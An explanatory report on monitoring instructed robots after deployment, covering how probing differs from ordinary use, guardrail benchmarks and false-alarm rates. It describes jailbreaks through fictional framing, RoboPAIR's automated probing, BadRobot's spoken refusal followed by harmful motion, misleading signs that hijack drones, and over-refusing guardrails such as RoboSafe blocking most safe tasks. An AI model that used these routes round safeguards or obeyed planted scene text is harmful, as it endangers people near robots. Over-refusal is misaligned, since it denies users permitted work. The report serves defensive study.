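# Monitoring robots after deployment: detecting adversarial probing and recording physical near misses

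## How instructed robots work and why they need watching after release

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot or vehicle. For decades, most robots repeated movements that engineers had programmed, usually behind a fence. Many newer robots take a spoken or written request in ordinary language and work out the movements themselves, using foundation models, which are large neural networks like those that run chatbots. Anyone within earshot may therefore be able to change what the robot does.

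Monitoring after deployment means collecting and studying data about such a robot once it starts work. Two kinds of event can give early warning of harm. Adversarial probing is the sending of a series of inputs to learn where a system's safeguards fail. A near miss is an unplanned event that caused no harm but easily could have, given a slight change in time or position. Accident statistics don't include either kind of event because nobody is hurt.

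### From a sentence to a movement

Suppose someone in a kitchen tells a robot "bring me the pan", and the pan is on the stove with hot oil in it. The request goes first to a planner, the model that turns an instruction into a sequence of steps. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a current planner, accepts text, images, video and audio and produces text, according to its model card (Google DeepMind, 2026). For the pan, the steps might be to go to the stove, grasp the handle, lift the pan, carry it to the table and put it down. The model can also coordinate several robots, according to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026).

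Each step then goes to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot motions. Some robots have no separate planner, so the request goes straight to the VLA and there is no written plan. The VLA may also run on the robot itself, like the one in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026). The instruction and images then need not reach a server, so anyone who wants to study them later has to store them on the robot or arrange an upload.

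A motion controller converts the motions into motor commands and corrects them many times a second. Safety functions run alongside it and compare the robot's distance, speed or force with a safety boundary, a stated physical limit that the robot should not cross. If the arm comes too close to a person, a safety function triggers an automatic halt called a protective stop. Engineers call the stop safety-rated when it meets a standard that limits how often it may fail.

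A guardrail is a separate check that can block an instruction, a plan or an action that it classes as unsafe, so it can be placed at several points along this path. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) reports that in tests with colleagues, AI-controlled robots refused a plain command to hit someone but complied with hazardous requests phrased as dialogue for a film script. Google DeepMind lists new jailbreaking techniques among the foreseeable misuses in its *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card*. It advises robot builders to combine the VLA with a reasoning model that understands hazards and with low-level controllers that prevent collisions and regulate force.

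Every stage produces data that a monitor could keep, and every stage leaves something out.

| Stage | What a monitor could store | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Audio, transcript, time, user account if there is one | What the pan holds and who stands near it |
| Planner | Written steps, refusals, requests for human help | Whether the robot can carry out the steps safely |
| Guardrail | Each verdict and the rule behind it | Whether the verdict was right |
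| VLA | Camera images, current step, resulting motion | Why the model produced that motion |
| Motion controller | Intended and actual positions, speeds and forces | What the robot is carrying and whom it could hurt |
| Safety function | Time and trigger of each protective stop | Close calls that never reached the trigger |
| Movement | Whatever cameras and touch sensors pick up | A splash or a fright outside their range |

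The planner's refusals and calls for help are especially worth monitoring because they show when the system detected a problem. Google DeepMind (2026) has introduced a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that measures how well its planner refuses unsafe tool calls involving the VLA and asks for a human when uncertain. The benchmark score summarises this behaviour before release, while a log from a real kitchen would show which requests cause the planner to refuse or ask for help.

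### Fleets and remote operators

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot system into four layers: the sensors and motors; the operating system and the middleware that carries messages between components; the models that perceive and decide; and the cloud services that deliver updates and gather data from many machines. Robots seldom work alone, and the cloud layer makes a group of them a fleet, which one organisation manages together, often with shared models and a single management console.

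Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET argues in Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* that attackers rarely enter through the machine itself. He says stolen passwords, the console and the update channel are easier ways in, and whoever controls them may influence many robots at once. ESET sells protection against such attacks, but the argument holds up regardless of who makes it. Robots with the same software tend to share its weaknesses, so a trick that works on one will probably work on others. For the same reason, a warning from one robot can protect the rest if somebody collects it.

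A remote operator is a person who steers a robot from elsewhere or takes over when its AI cannot handle a task. The home humanoid NEO, from the company 1X, was on sale for about $20,000 by October 2026, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, describes AI handling some tasks and people connecting for the rest. In either arrangement, monitoring has to establish who was in control, because a clumsy swing of the pan means something different if it came from a tired operator rather than a model.

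### Where the robots are

Humanoids are the most closely counted type of robot. In December, 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reported that the market research firm Counterpoint Research put shipments at more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the year so far. Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth. 杨's *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (2026) gives Counterpoint's figures for the first half of the year, when entertainment, research, education and data collection made up more than 60% of shipments, visitor guidance and retail about 19%, manufacturing 13% and logistics 5%.

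These numbers are uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three counts for the same half-year: 19,100 worldwide from one firm, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance for Chinese makers alone. Shipment counts also combine robots that interpret free-form requests with robots that perform a fixed dance routine, and they exclude robot arms and vehicles. They give a rough idea of how many robots are now near people, but don't show how many of those robots a passer-by could persuade to do something they shouldn't.

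Google DeepMind introduced a new VLA in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety for real-world environments. The work that depends most on such models is still largely at the trial stage. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids into warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). In 30 unfamiliar homes, robots from the company Figure completed 56% of trials of whole household tasks, up from 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026). The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) nevertheless suggests that humanoids may go into homes first. If so, they will be working where they still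 often fail, among people with no safety training.

### Testing, stopping and monitoring

Testing before release checks whether a robot is fit to start work. During work, a real-time safety function slows or halts a single robot within a fraction of a second, in response to what is happening at that moment. Monitoring takes hours or months and can cover a whole fleet. It doesn't stop robots by itself, but people use its findings to change a model, move a safety boundary, suspend an account or withdraw a robot. The same signal can serve both real-time safety and monitoring. For example, a protective stop prevents a collision at a stove, and an engineer can learn from the record a week later that the stove is a problem area.

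In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out the wider problem in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), who held three workshops with more than 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers. They count a system as deployed once it is in at least partial working operation, so a warehouse pilot with five robots would qualify. In their account, monitoring is meant to confirm that the system works reliably and as expected in real conditions, track outputs that nobody foresaw, and find unexpected consequences of putting AI into new or changing settings. For the kitchen robot, that means checking whether it still brings the pan, whether it sometimes takes an odd route, and whether the family has begun to leave small children alone with it.

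Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Physical safety has no category of its own. Near misses would fall partly under functionality, and probing under security. Yet the only barrier the document lists specifically for security is that a model may behave deceptively when it detects monitoring, which is a different problem from a person patiently testing the model's limits.

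Several of the general gaps carry over to robots, and some get worse. Participants reported that they lacked trusted standards for monitoring and that it was unclear what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly. Reliable correct answers for checking a system's behaviour are often late, expensive or missing. Companies have little incentive to share incidents, and monitoring can itself invade privacy. Logs are scattered across different systems. For a robot, the transcript could be in the cloud, the joint forces on the machine, and the protective stops in a safety controller from another supplier. This evidence covers what practitioners and researchers find difficult but does not test any remedies.

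### The case for monitoring, and an objection

The argument for watching robots after release rests on four premises.

1. Conditions change after release.
2. Tests before release cover few of the situations a robot will meet.
3. People who want a robot to misbehave adapt when a method fails.
4. Some physical harm cannot be undone.

If all four hold, the organisation running the robot needs information from actual use, and needs it before anyone gets hurt.

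After release, robots receive software updates, their sensors drift, and their owners buy new furniture. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) concludes that evidence for one robot body, set of tasks or configuration does not automatically hold after a material change. It also explains that tests cover little because laboratories restrict the objects, the workspace, the length of tasks and the behaviour of people, and that average scores can hide rare failures. Barez contrasts robots with self-driving cars, which operate among traffic rules, lights and mapped roads that have no equivalent in a kitchen or a hospital room.

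There is less evidence about attackers. Barez and colleagues, researchers who set out to test robots, got past the safeguards by moving from blunt commands to fictional framing. Their result shows that the method works, but only monitoring could show how often strangers try it on robots in service.

Robots differ from chatbots in that their mistakes can cause irreversible harm. A chatbot company can learn a good deal from bad answers that users report, because many of those answers hurt nobody. A robot company that waits for burn injuries before examining how its robots carry pans acts too late. This is the reason to study probing and near misses, which happen earlier and do less harm. It does not prove that they predict injuries or that a monitor will catch them.

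Someone who accepts these premises might still doubt that robots need watching after release, because industry already has certified limits that hold whatever the AI decides. These limits come from a strong tradition, which Feng and colleagues trace from IEC 61508 and ISO 10218, standards aimed at random hardware failures and systematic software faults, to ISO/TS 15066, which tabulates how much force, pressure and energy a human body can bear from a robot working beside it. Barez wants more such limits, including zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. Janosik does too, and told Computer Weekly that AI may choose how to do a task but "should never decide whether fundamental safety rules apply".

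The objection is largely right for a bare robot arm. If the hardware caps the force, no instruction can make the arm hit harder. But the objection fails for the pan, because a hand that moves slowly, within every limit on speed and force, can still pour hot oil over someone's foot. Barez makes the same point with a kettle, whose tilt and flow are identical whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Limits on the robot's body don't cover everything it can do with objects, and a rule such as "never tip a hot pan near a person" needs the kind of perception that the hardware was supposed to make unnecessary.

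*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that a robot can cause harm by stopping abruptly while it is balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with a person. Certified limits also rest on assumptions about brakes, sensors and calibration that wear can undermine, and on finite testing, which cannot rule out very rare events. It is therefore sensible to keep the limits and monitor how they perform. A protective stop is far more useful than a log at the moment of danger, but it only halts the arm. Somebody still has to notice patterns across stops, such as the same arm stopping forty times in a month beside the same stove.

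### Two streams of evidence

Monitoring uses two streams of data. The instruction stream contains requests, plans, refusals and guardrail verdicts. The physical stream contains distances, speeds, forces, protective stops and images of what happened.

A monitor that recorded only the physical stream would miss most failed probing. If a person asks the robot in six different ways to throw the pan and it refuses each time, the person has learned something about the safeguards, but the arm has stayed still and the motor data look like those of an idle robot.

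Monitoring only the instructions has the opposite weakness, because it can miss physical danger. "Bring me the pan" is a harmless request, and the transcript reads the same even if the robot moves the pan within ten centimetres of a child's face. Feng and colleagues note that instructions without any harmful language can still lead to hazardous actions, and that text-based guardrails do not check whether an action respects the limits of the robot's body, surroundings or hardware. Some attacks do not use language at all. False signals sent to a robot's lidar, the sensor that measures distance with laser light, can impair its ability to detect obstacles without anything unusual appearing in the instructions.

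Each of the two streams also helps to interpret the other. A near miss after an ordinary request suggests a fault in perception, planning or control, which needs an engineering fix. A near miss with the same distance between the pan and the child, but after a dozen odd requests from one account, suggests that somebody was steering the robot towards it. The remedy may then be to block the account and warn the rest of the fleet.

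## What adversarial probing is and how it differs from ordinary use

A dozen odd requests from one account may come from somebody looking for a weakness in the robot, or from somebody the robot keeps mishearing. Adversarial probing has three parts:

1. A person, or a program working for that person, sends the robot repeated inputs.
2. The inputs change in light of how the robot responds.
3. The person is trying to find where the robot's safeguards fail.

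A log can show the repetition, and often whether each new input followed from the last response. It doesn't record the person's reason for asking, so a monitor can only infer their aim.

The definition covers anyone who wants to find a failure, whether or not they want to hurt someone. It is broader than the everyday meaning of "adversarial", which suggests malice, so that it includes people who find a dangerous weakness for fun and post it online, where an attacker can use it.

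### Where the definition draws the line

Probing involves a series of requests, so a single harmful request does not qualify. The University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* describes a YouTuber who used a voice command to make a robot dog with a flamethrower shoot flames at him. A guardrail should block a command like that, but a monitor cannot detect probing from one command.

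Probing also differs from a finished attack. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) counts something as an attack only if the robot's actions change the environment to match the attacker's goal, for example by starting a fire. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, give three conditions for this: the model must accept the harmful aim, the planner must produce a plan that serves it, and the robot must be able to carry out the plan. Many requests that a model accepts still fail because the object is out of reach or a collision limit prevents the movement. Probing can succeed without meeting any of these conditions, because even a refusal gives the prober information.

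Authorised testing meets all three parts of the definition. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes several methods for red-teaming robots, which means attacking them deliberately to find their weaknesses. One of these methods runs on real machines. Authorised testers have permission, unlike other probers, but a monitor can't detect that from the inputs. Testers therefore need to register their accounts, robots and working hours beforehand, or the monitor will flag them too.

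On the definition used here, wondering what a robot can do is ordinary use, but wondering how to get past its refusals is probing. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who deliberately pushed chatbots into misbehaving. Most did it out of curiosity or for fun, some because they worried about the harm chatbots might do, and the researchers classed the activity as non-malicious. But they recruited people who were active in public discussions of jailbreaking, and anyone planning a crime would probably have kept quiet, so the interviews show only that harmless motives are common among people who talk openly about it.

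A user who rewords a misunderstood command is not probing, and robots give people good reason to reword. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) reports that asking a robot to "pick up" a red ball and asking it to "grab" the same ball can lead to different behaviour. What the user does after a success may help to distinguish rewording from probing. Someone who wants a pan will usually stop asking once the robot brings it, while a prober who has got one forbidden action may well try for another.

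### What a robot gives away

A chatbot responds mostly in words, but a robot also moves, and its movements can show a prober how far a request got. For example, a prober might ask a robot to carry a hot pan past someone's chair. If the robot refuses at once, a safeguard probably reacted to the words or the plan. If it lifts the pan and then puts it down, the request got through the planner and something later blocked it. If a protective stop halts the arm 40 centimetres from the chair, the prober learns roughly where the safety boundary is.

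Hesitation is a weaker clue, because a pause might mean that a guardrail is checking the plan or only that the network connection is slow. All of this is inferred from how such robots work, not from observations of real probers.

The most revealing response is a spoken refusal followed by movement. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BadRobot*, found that a planner could decline a harmful request in its reply to the user and still send the matching commands to the robot. Developers had trained the underlying models to refuse in conversation, and that training carried over poorly to commands written as code. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe how the same mismatch could arise inside a VLA. Given a camera image *o* and a hostile request *p*, the model may satisfy both of these at once:

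P(refusal | *o*, *p*) ≈ 1  and  Σ P(*a* | *o*, *p*) > γ

The sum runs over all unsafe actions *a*, and γ is the probability threshold at which the robot acts. When both conditions hold, the model is almost certain to say no, but the unsafe actions together are likely enough for one of them to go ahead. Both conditions can hold at once because the refusal and the action are separate outputs. The formula shows how this mismatch is possible but does not measure how common it is.

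A refusal in the transcript doesn't prove that the robot did nothing. If a monitor counts every spoken refusal as a success for the safeguards, it will misclassify the cases that matter most to a prober, where the robot refuses aloud but moves anyway. A monitor therefore has to check each refusal against the motion that followed.

### RoboPAIR, BadRobot and the later surveys

Two projects from 2024 showed that people could jailbreak robots as well as chatbots. In *BadRobot*, released in July, Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the model inside the robot and can only talk to the robot, like any other user. They wrote 277 harmful requests for physical action and tested them on several planning systems, in simulation and with a real robot arm. Besides the mismatch between words and actions, they exploited the fact that a jailbroken language model passes harmful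 commands on to the robot, and that a planner may not foresee the consequences of a harmless-sounding instruction. They count a robot as jailbroken if either its words or its actions break a safety rule. This standard is looser than requiring a harmful end state, so their results are not directly comparable with later ones.

RoboPAIR, an algorithm developed at the University of Pennsylvania, followed in October. It automates probing by sending a robot input after input, using the responses to choose the next, until one gets past the robot's safeguards. Wojcik (2024), in *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots*, reports that it took only days to reach a 100% jailbreak rate on three systems: a Unitree Go2 robot dog, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal and a self-driving system in an Nvidia simulator. That rate comes from the researchers' own tests on models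 from 2024, and current planners may be harder to jailbreak.

In a 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues report that jailbreaks written for chatbots often fail on robots, because the resulting plans contain errors or call for functions that the robot doesn't have. They also say that attackers without inside knowledge rely on extensive trial and error. Both points favour monitoring, because an attacker who can't copy a working input from the internet has to experiment, and experiments leave records. However, Zhang and colleagues designed the attacks in *BadRobot* to work without a long search on the target, so these attacks would leave fewer records. How much warning a monitor gets depends on which kind of attack people actually use, which laboratory work can't determine.

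Research has also moved away from attacks made through spoken requests. Of the 58 attack studies that Liu and colleagues collected up to August 2026, 29 involve cameras and other sensors and 29 involve the interface that turns plans into actions, with some studies in both groups. They caution that it is easy to overemphasise direct instructions. They also note that the number of papers measures researchers' interest, not the frequency of attacks, so a fleet manager cannot use these surveys to estimate how much probing to expect.

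### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, recommend monitoring software built on language models for near-copies of refused requests, sudden changes in a session's apparent purpose, inputs that claim a debugging mode, and use that keeps approaching a quota without exceeding it. The table adapts such signs to robots, but their value on deployed robots is unproven.

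| Pattern | Why a prober might produce it | Innocent explanation | What could help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording after a refusal | To find a wording that gets through | The robot misheard, or refused something safe | The audio, and whether the request was in fact dangerous |
| Splitting a refused task into steps | Each step may look harmless by itself | People simplify tasks for a robot that seems confused | Whether the steps add up to the refused task |
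| False claims of authority or a test mode | To obtain looser rules | A technician's access expired last week and nobody said so | The list of authorised staff and tests |
| Repeated requests near a limit | To find where the robot stops | The job itself lies near the limit, as in a narrow corridor | The work order and the layout of the site |
| The same wording on many robots | Somebody is reusing or sharing an input | A manual, a training course or a popular video | Where the wording first appeared |

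The first innocent explanation, that people are retrying a reasonable job the robot refused, is probably common. Li, Yin and colleagues describe over-refusal, in which a cautious safety filter blocks valid actions that come close to a boundary. When a robot has this fault, repeated attempts by ordinary users will make its logs look suspicious.

Two signs from the same account can share an innocent explanation, so they should not be counted as twice the evidence of one. For example, a user whose robot keeps failing will reword the request and also break it into steps. Two signs count as independent evidence only if an ordinary user would seldom produce both. Linking inputs across days or robots raises further difficulties, which belong under stateful monitoring.

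### Four people and one robot

The invented examples below describe particular people, to make the definition easier to judge. The studies of motive looked at adults using chatbots, so they offer only indirect support.

Suppose a nine-year-old tells a robot to hit her brother. It refuses, she laughs, and she tries "tap him", then "tickle him hard", using each refusal to choose her next words. She is probing if she wants to find out what will make the robot do it, rather than just to make her brother squeal, although nobody would call her an attacker. Her brother is in equal danger either way, so the robot should stay equally cautious, and the sensible response is to tell her parents.

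A warehouse worker asks a robot to hand him boxes from a little closer each time, until it stops. Like someone probing the robot, he repeats a request, varies it and watches what happens. But he is learning where the safeguard takes effect so that he can plan his work around it, which is part of using a machine competently. If he then finds the stopping distance inconvenient and starts looking for a way to get the robot past it so that he can finish his shift sooner, he is probing. The change may not show in his first few requests.

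A safety researcher's testing fully meets the definition of adversarial probing. The RoboPAIR team told the companies about the weaknesses before publishing, which is good evidence of its purpose, but such evidence is only available after the testing. Permission can also be partial, since a researcher who buys a robot and tests it at home has permission as its owner but may not have the manufacturer's. A manufacturer monitoring its whole fleet would see this researcher as an unregistered prober.

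The hardest case for a monitor is a speaker whose accent causes speech recognition errors. Suppose she asks for a pan, the speech recogniser mistakes a word, and the robot refuses the request as dangerous. She tries again more slowly, then in other words. She clearly isn't probing, because she just wants the pan, but a monitor that uses only transcripts would detect a refused request followed by several variations on it. If the recogniser makes more mistakes with some accents, the monitor will also wrongly flag some groups of people more often than others.

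### From a pattern to an intention

Someone who concludes from a log that a user is an attacker is relying on a chain of four premises:

1. One person, or a group acting together, sent the inputs.
2. That person varied them in response to what the robot did.
3. The purpose was to find where the safeguards fail.
4. The person meant to use the failure to hurt someone.

The first premise may not hold where people share a robot. A family may have one account for five people and their guests. Some inputs don't come from a user. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) lists routes by which outside instructions can enter, including web pages, messages from other AI agents, the robot's own memory and text the robot reads with its cameras.

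The second premise fails when the machine causes the variation. For example, a speech recogniser can produce three different transcripts of one sentence spoken three times. The premise also fails when two people happen to ask for similar things an hour apart.

To establish the third premise, a monitor would have to rule out other purposes that produce the same inputs, chiefly getting a job done. Zhang, Wang and colleagues concede that a legitimate complex instruction may be indistinguishable from a malicious one. In such cases, a monitor can catch more attackers only by bothering more honest users.

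The fourth premise is the weakest, because harmless boundary-testing seems common. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly. About a quarter said they had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give, often out of curiosity, for fun or because they wanted the information.

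A calculation shows how much this matters. Let *h* be the share of users who mean harm and *q* the share of all other users who show the pattern, and assume that everyone who means harm shows it. Among the users whom the monitor flags, the share who mean harm is

*h* / (*h* + *q*(1 − *h*)).

If one user in a thousand means harm and *q* is a quarter, about one flagged user in 250 means harm. The one in a thousand is made up for the example. The quarter is probably too high for robots, because the survey counted people who had tried only once and people may feel sillier arguing with a machine in front of colleagues. But even if *q* were a hundred times smaller, fewer than three in ten flagged users would mean harm.

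The pattern is still useful, because different responses rest on different premises. An engineer can repair a safeguard without establishing any of the four, since wording that gets the robot to swing a pan at a person is dangerous whoever found it. The same reason justifies warning the operators of other robots. Suspending an account requires at least the first three premises, and accusing somebody of planning an assault requires all four, with evidence from outside the log. A monitor can therefore record "repeated variations on a refused request" as a fact and leave people to decide whether the user is an attacker.

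### What leaves no trail of instructions

Some attacks involve no probing that the robot's monitor could detect. Experiments on a physical robot are slow and visible to other people, so an attacker has reason to prepare away from the target, as Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) do in *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*.

Misleading text in the robot's surroundings is a separate problem. A robot with a modern vision model can read, and it may treat a sign or a note as an instruction. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from an attack on the sensors. The camera works and the robot reads the words correctly, but it wrongly treats them as if they came from the user. If somebody sticks a misleading note above the stove and a child then asks for the pan, the transcript contains only the child's harmless request.

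In research led from the University of California, Santa Cruz, text placed in the scene misled the AI in up to 95.5% of attempts when a drone was tracking an object, 81.8% in driving and 68.1% when a drone was choosing where to land, according to the university's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*. The drones flew in simulators and the driving tests used photographs of real roads. The effect also occurred outside simulation, where printed signs overrode the navigation of a small robot car in a university building. The tests used GPT-4o and InternVL, which newer models have overtaken, so the rates may be different for current planners.

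The monitor needs to track where each piece of text came from and whether the plan changed after the robot read it. A robot can't protect itself by ignoring all writing, because some of it, such as a wet-floor sign, deserves attention. Searching for threatening words isn't enough either. As Liu and colleagues point out, a polite sentence can do damage if it replaces the user's goal.

People can also probe a robot by changing its surroundings. Someone who puts up a sign, watches the robot, and comes back the next day with a different sign meets all three parts of the definition without giving an instruction. Any evidence will be in the camera images, and it is lost unless the robot stores them.

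Text can also do harm by making a robot too careful. *AuthGuard-R* describes attacks in which false but plausible warnings keep a robot stopped or distracted. In the logs this looks like good behaviour, because the robot stops for an apparent danger and nobody gets hurt. An arm that keeps stopping beside the same stove may have a faulty sensor, or it may be reading a false warning on the wall, and an engineer would need the images to tell which.

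## Checking one instruction or plan at a time

A stateless monitor judges each instruction or session without using anything that came before. Most robot guardrails work this way. They are meant to block dangerous requests, but each block also adds to the monitoring log a record that a person requested, or a planner produced, something a check classified as unsafe. The log becomes less useful as the guardrail misses more attacks or flags more harmless requests.

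### Where a guardrail acts

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* distinguishes three points at which a guardrail can act. At the perception stage it checks the instruction, sometimes with a camera image, before planning begins. At the planning stage it checks the finished plan before the robot moves. At the control stage it checks each action just before the robot carries it out.

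Someone might ask a robot to tip a hot pan over a sleeping dog and present the request as a scene from a film. A perception-stage check can examine only the wording and perhaps a picture, so the film story may get the request through. A planning-stage check can examine the step "tilt the pan above the dog", which is harder to disguise. A control-stage check has the most information about the scene, but it runs when the robot is already holding the pan.

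Checking the instruction can stop an attack much sooner than checking the plan. When the classifier Llama Guard 3 Vision blocked an attack from the instruction text alone, the episode ended after 2–6% of the time an unguarded run took. Blocking the plan took 30–88% of that time because the planner had to finish first.

Engineers can learn from the stage at which an action was blocked, as well as from the block itself. If a control-stage check stops an action that two earlier checks passed, those earlier checks have a gap. A block at the perception stage happens before the robot has made a plan, so the log can't show what the robot would have done.

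Robots without a separate planner have fewer points where an instruction or plan can be checked. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) studies vision-language-action models (VLAs) that output only actions. These models cannot refuse an instruction, so any refusal has to come from a check outside the model.

### How a guardrail decides

The simplest guardrails use fixed rules. AgentSpec checks each action against rules people wrote in advance. This takes almost no time but covers only the dangers they thought of.

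*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which uses a language model to write rules for the scene. The model receives general principles, such as not harming people, and a map of what the robot has found. It turns them into formulas in temporal logic, a notation for what must or must not happen over a sequence of steps. A program then accepts the robot's plan only if it satisfies every formula. The rule-writing model never receives the user's words, so a jailbreak cannot reach it directly.

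Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the formulas, but the proof doesn't show that the formulas are right. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, give an example in which the danger was an oven left on with its door open. RoboGuard produced

G ¬switchoff(oven),

which means "at every step, do not switch the oven off". The plan satisfied this rule and went ahead.

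*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail that writes a short executable test for each action. It can allow a robot to switch on a microwave containing food but block the same action if there is a fork inside. It also checks earlier steps in the current task for anything left unfinished, such as a stove the robot switched on but has not switched off.

A classifier can instead learn from labelled examples. *EMBGuard* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses 15,100 pairs of an image and a proposed action. In some pairs, a hazard is visible but the action avoids it. For example, if a plant sits above a power strip, watering the plant is dangerous but moving the power strip away is safe. General-purpose models often fail to make this distinction, and Gemini-2.5-Pro classified 83.3% of the harmless cases as risky. EMBGuard cannot detect hazards outside the camera's view, such as a lit stove, and it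 needs a description of the action in words, which a VLA doesn't provide.

The third method is a debate between several language models. In *MADRA* (Wang, Zhao and Zhang, 2025), each model outputs a verdict on the instruction and the reasons for it. A separate critic model scores the reasons for logic, evidence, clarity and coverage of the risks, and the debaters revise their verdicts. The debate ends when all the verdicts match, or with a majority vote after a fixed number of rounds.

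### The October 2026 benchmark

Developers usually choose the tests for their own guardrails. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* tested these six guardrails on the same 300 unsafe and 300 safe household tasks in a simulator. Five attacks from the BadRobot, RoboPAIR and POEX projects disguised the unsafe instructions. The planner was either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2.

The benchmark measures failure in two ways. The bypass rate is the share of unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes. The hazard success rate is the share in which the harm happens in the simulator, and it is usually lower because the robot can fail to complete the harmful task.

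The table gives averages over the five attacks for text-only guardrails. In each pair, the first figure is for GPT-4o and the second is for DeepSeek-V3.2. The last column is for DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Bypass rate | Hazard success rate | Safe instructions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | – | 47.7% / 41.9% | – |
| Llama Guard | Instruction | 40.0% / 40.3% | 20.1% / 17.7% | 2.7% |
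| Llama Guard | Plan | 44.4% / 48.3% | 21.2% / 20.2% | 18.4% |
| EMBGuard | Instruction | 33.1% / 32.1% | 19.7% / 17.5% | 18.1% |
| EMBGuard | Plan | 38.0% / 40.3% | 19.6% / 18.2% | 26.8% |
| MADRA | Instruction | 22.1% / 47.9% | 13.4% / 24.6% | 5.7% |
| RoboGuard | Plan | 82.1% / 92.7% | 23.9% / 23.7% | 3.3% |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 80.5% / 79.9% | 35.6% / 31.6% | 3.7% |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 7.2% / 22.5% | 5.8% / 15.1% | 74.9% |

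With GPT-4o as the planner and no guardrail, 47.74% of attacks ended in harm. Every guardrail reduced that figure, and RoboSafe reduced it the most, to 5.75%. But with the same planner, RoboSafe blocked 91% of safe instructions, and the robot completed only 11.33% of its safe tasks, compared with 64.77% without a guardrail.

RoboGuard had a bypass rate above 80% but still halved the harm. The benchmark attributes this to replanning, in which RoboGuard sends a rejected plan back for the planner to repair. That explanation works only if the bypass rate counts repaired plans as bypasses, even though a repair is an intervention. A monitoring log should record repairs separately, or it will miss attacks that the guardrail handled this way.

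Adding camera images weakened detection. Llama Guard's bypass rate with GPT-4o rose from 40.00% to 54.46% when it checked instructions, and EMBGuard's rose from 33.07% to 64.07%. The benchmark suggests that a picture of an ordinary kitchen makes a dangerous request look ordinary too. Images also reduced the number of safe instructions blocked, so part of the effect may be that the classifiers became more lenient overall. This result doesn't show that robots should ignore their cameras, because the danger in these attacks was mostly in the words, and a request like "bring me the pan" can be dangerous because of what is in the scene.

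Both planners are older than today's, and newer ones may refuse more attacks or carry them out more competently. Taheri and colleagues repeated one of their tests, a set of 70 attacks, with the newer Gemini-3.1-flash-lite in place of GPT-4o. RoboGuard still let through 10% of the attacks, and SafePlan, another guardrail that checks plans against logical conditions, let through about 7%.

### Thousands of false alarms for each real one

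Llama Guard, when given both instructions and images, had the lowest false positive rate in the benchmark, at 1.67%. Attacks on a real fleet are probably rare, so even at this rate, a large share of alarms could be false.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 robots that each receive 50 instructions a day, and one instruction in 100,000 is an attack. The fleet then receives 500,000 instructions a day, of which five are attacks. These numbers are hypothetical, since nobody has published the rate of attacks on working robots. With the benchmark's false positive rate and its 54.46% bypass rate, the daily alarms are:

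- false alarms: 499,995 × 0.0167 ≈ 8,350
- true alarms: 5 × (1 − 0.5446) ≈ 2.3

Reviewers would get two or three real attacks a day among 8,350 false alarms, or about one real attack in every 3,700 alarms. At a minute per alarm, checking them would take 17 people eight hours a day, and they would never see the other two or three attacks. RoboSafe would catch four or five of the five attacks, but at 91% it would also raise about 455,000 false alarms.

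The earlier formula for flagged users also works for alarms, once it allows for missed attacks. If *a* is the share of instructions that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks detected and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*ad* / (*ad* + *f*(1 − *a*)).

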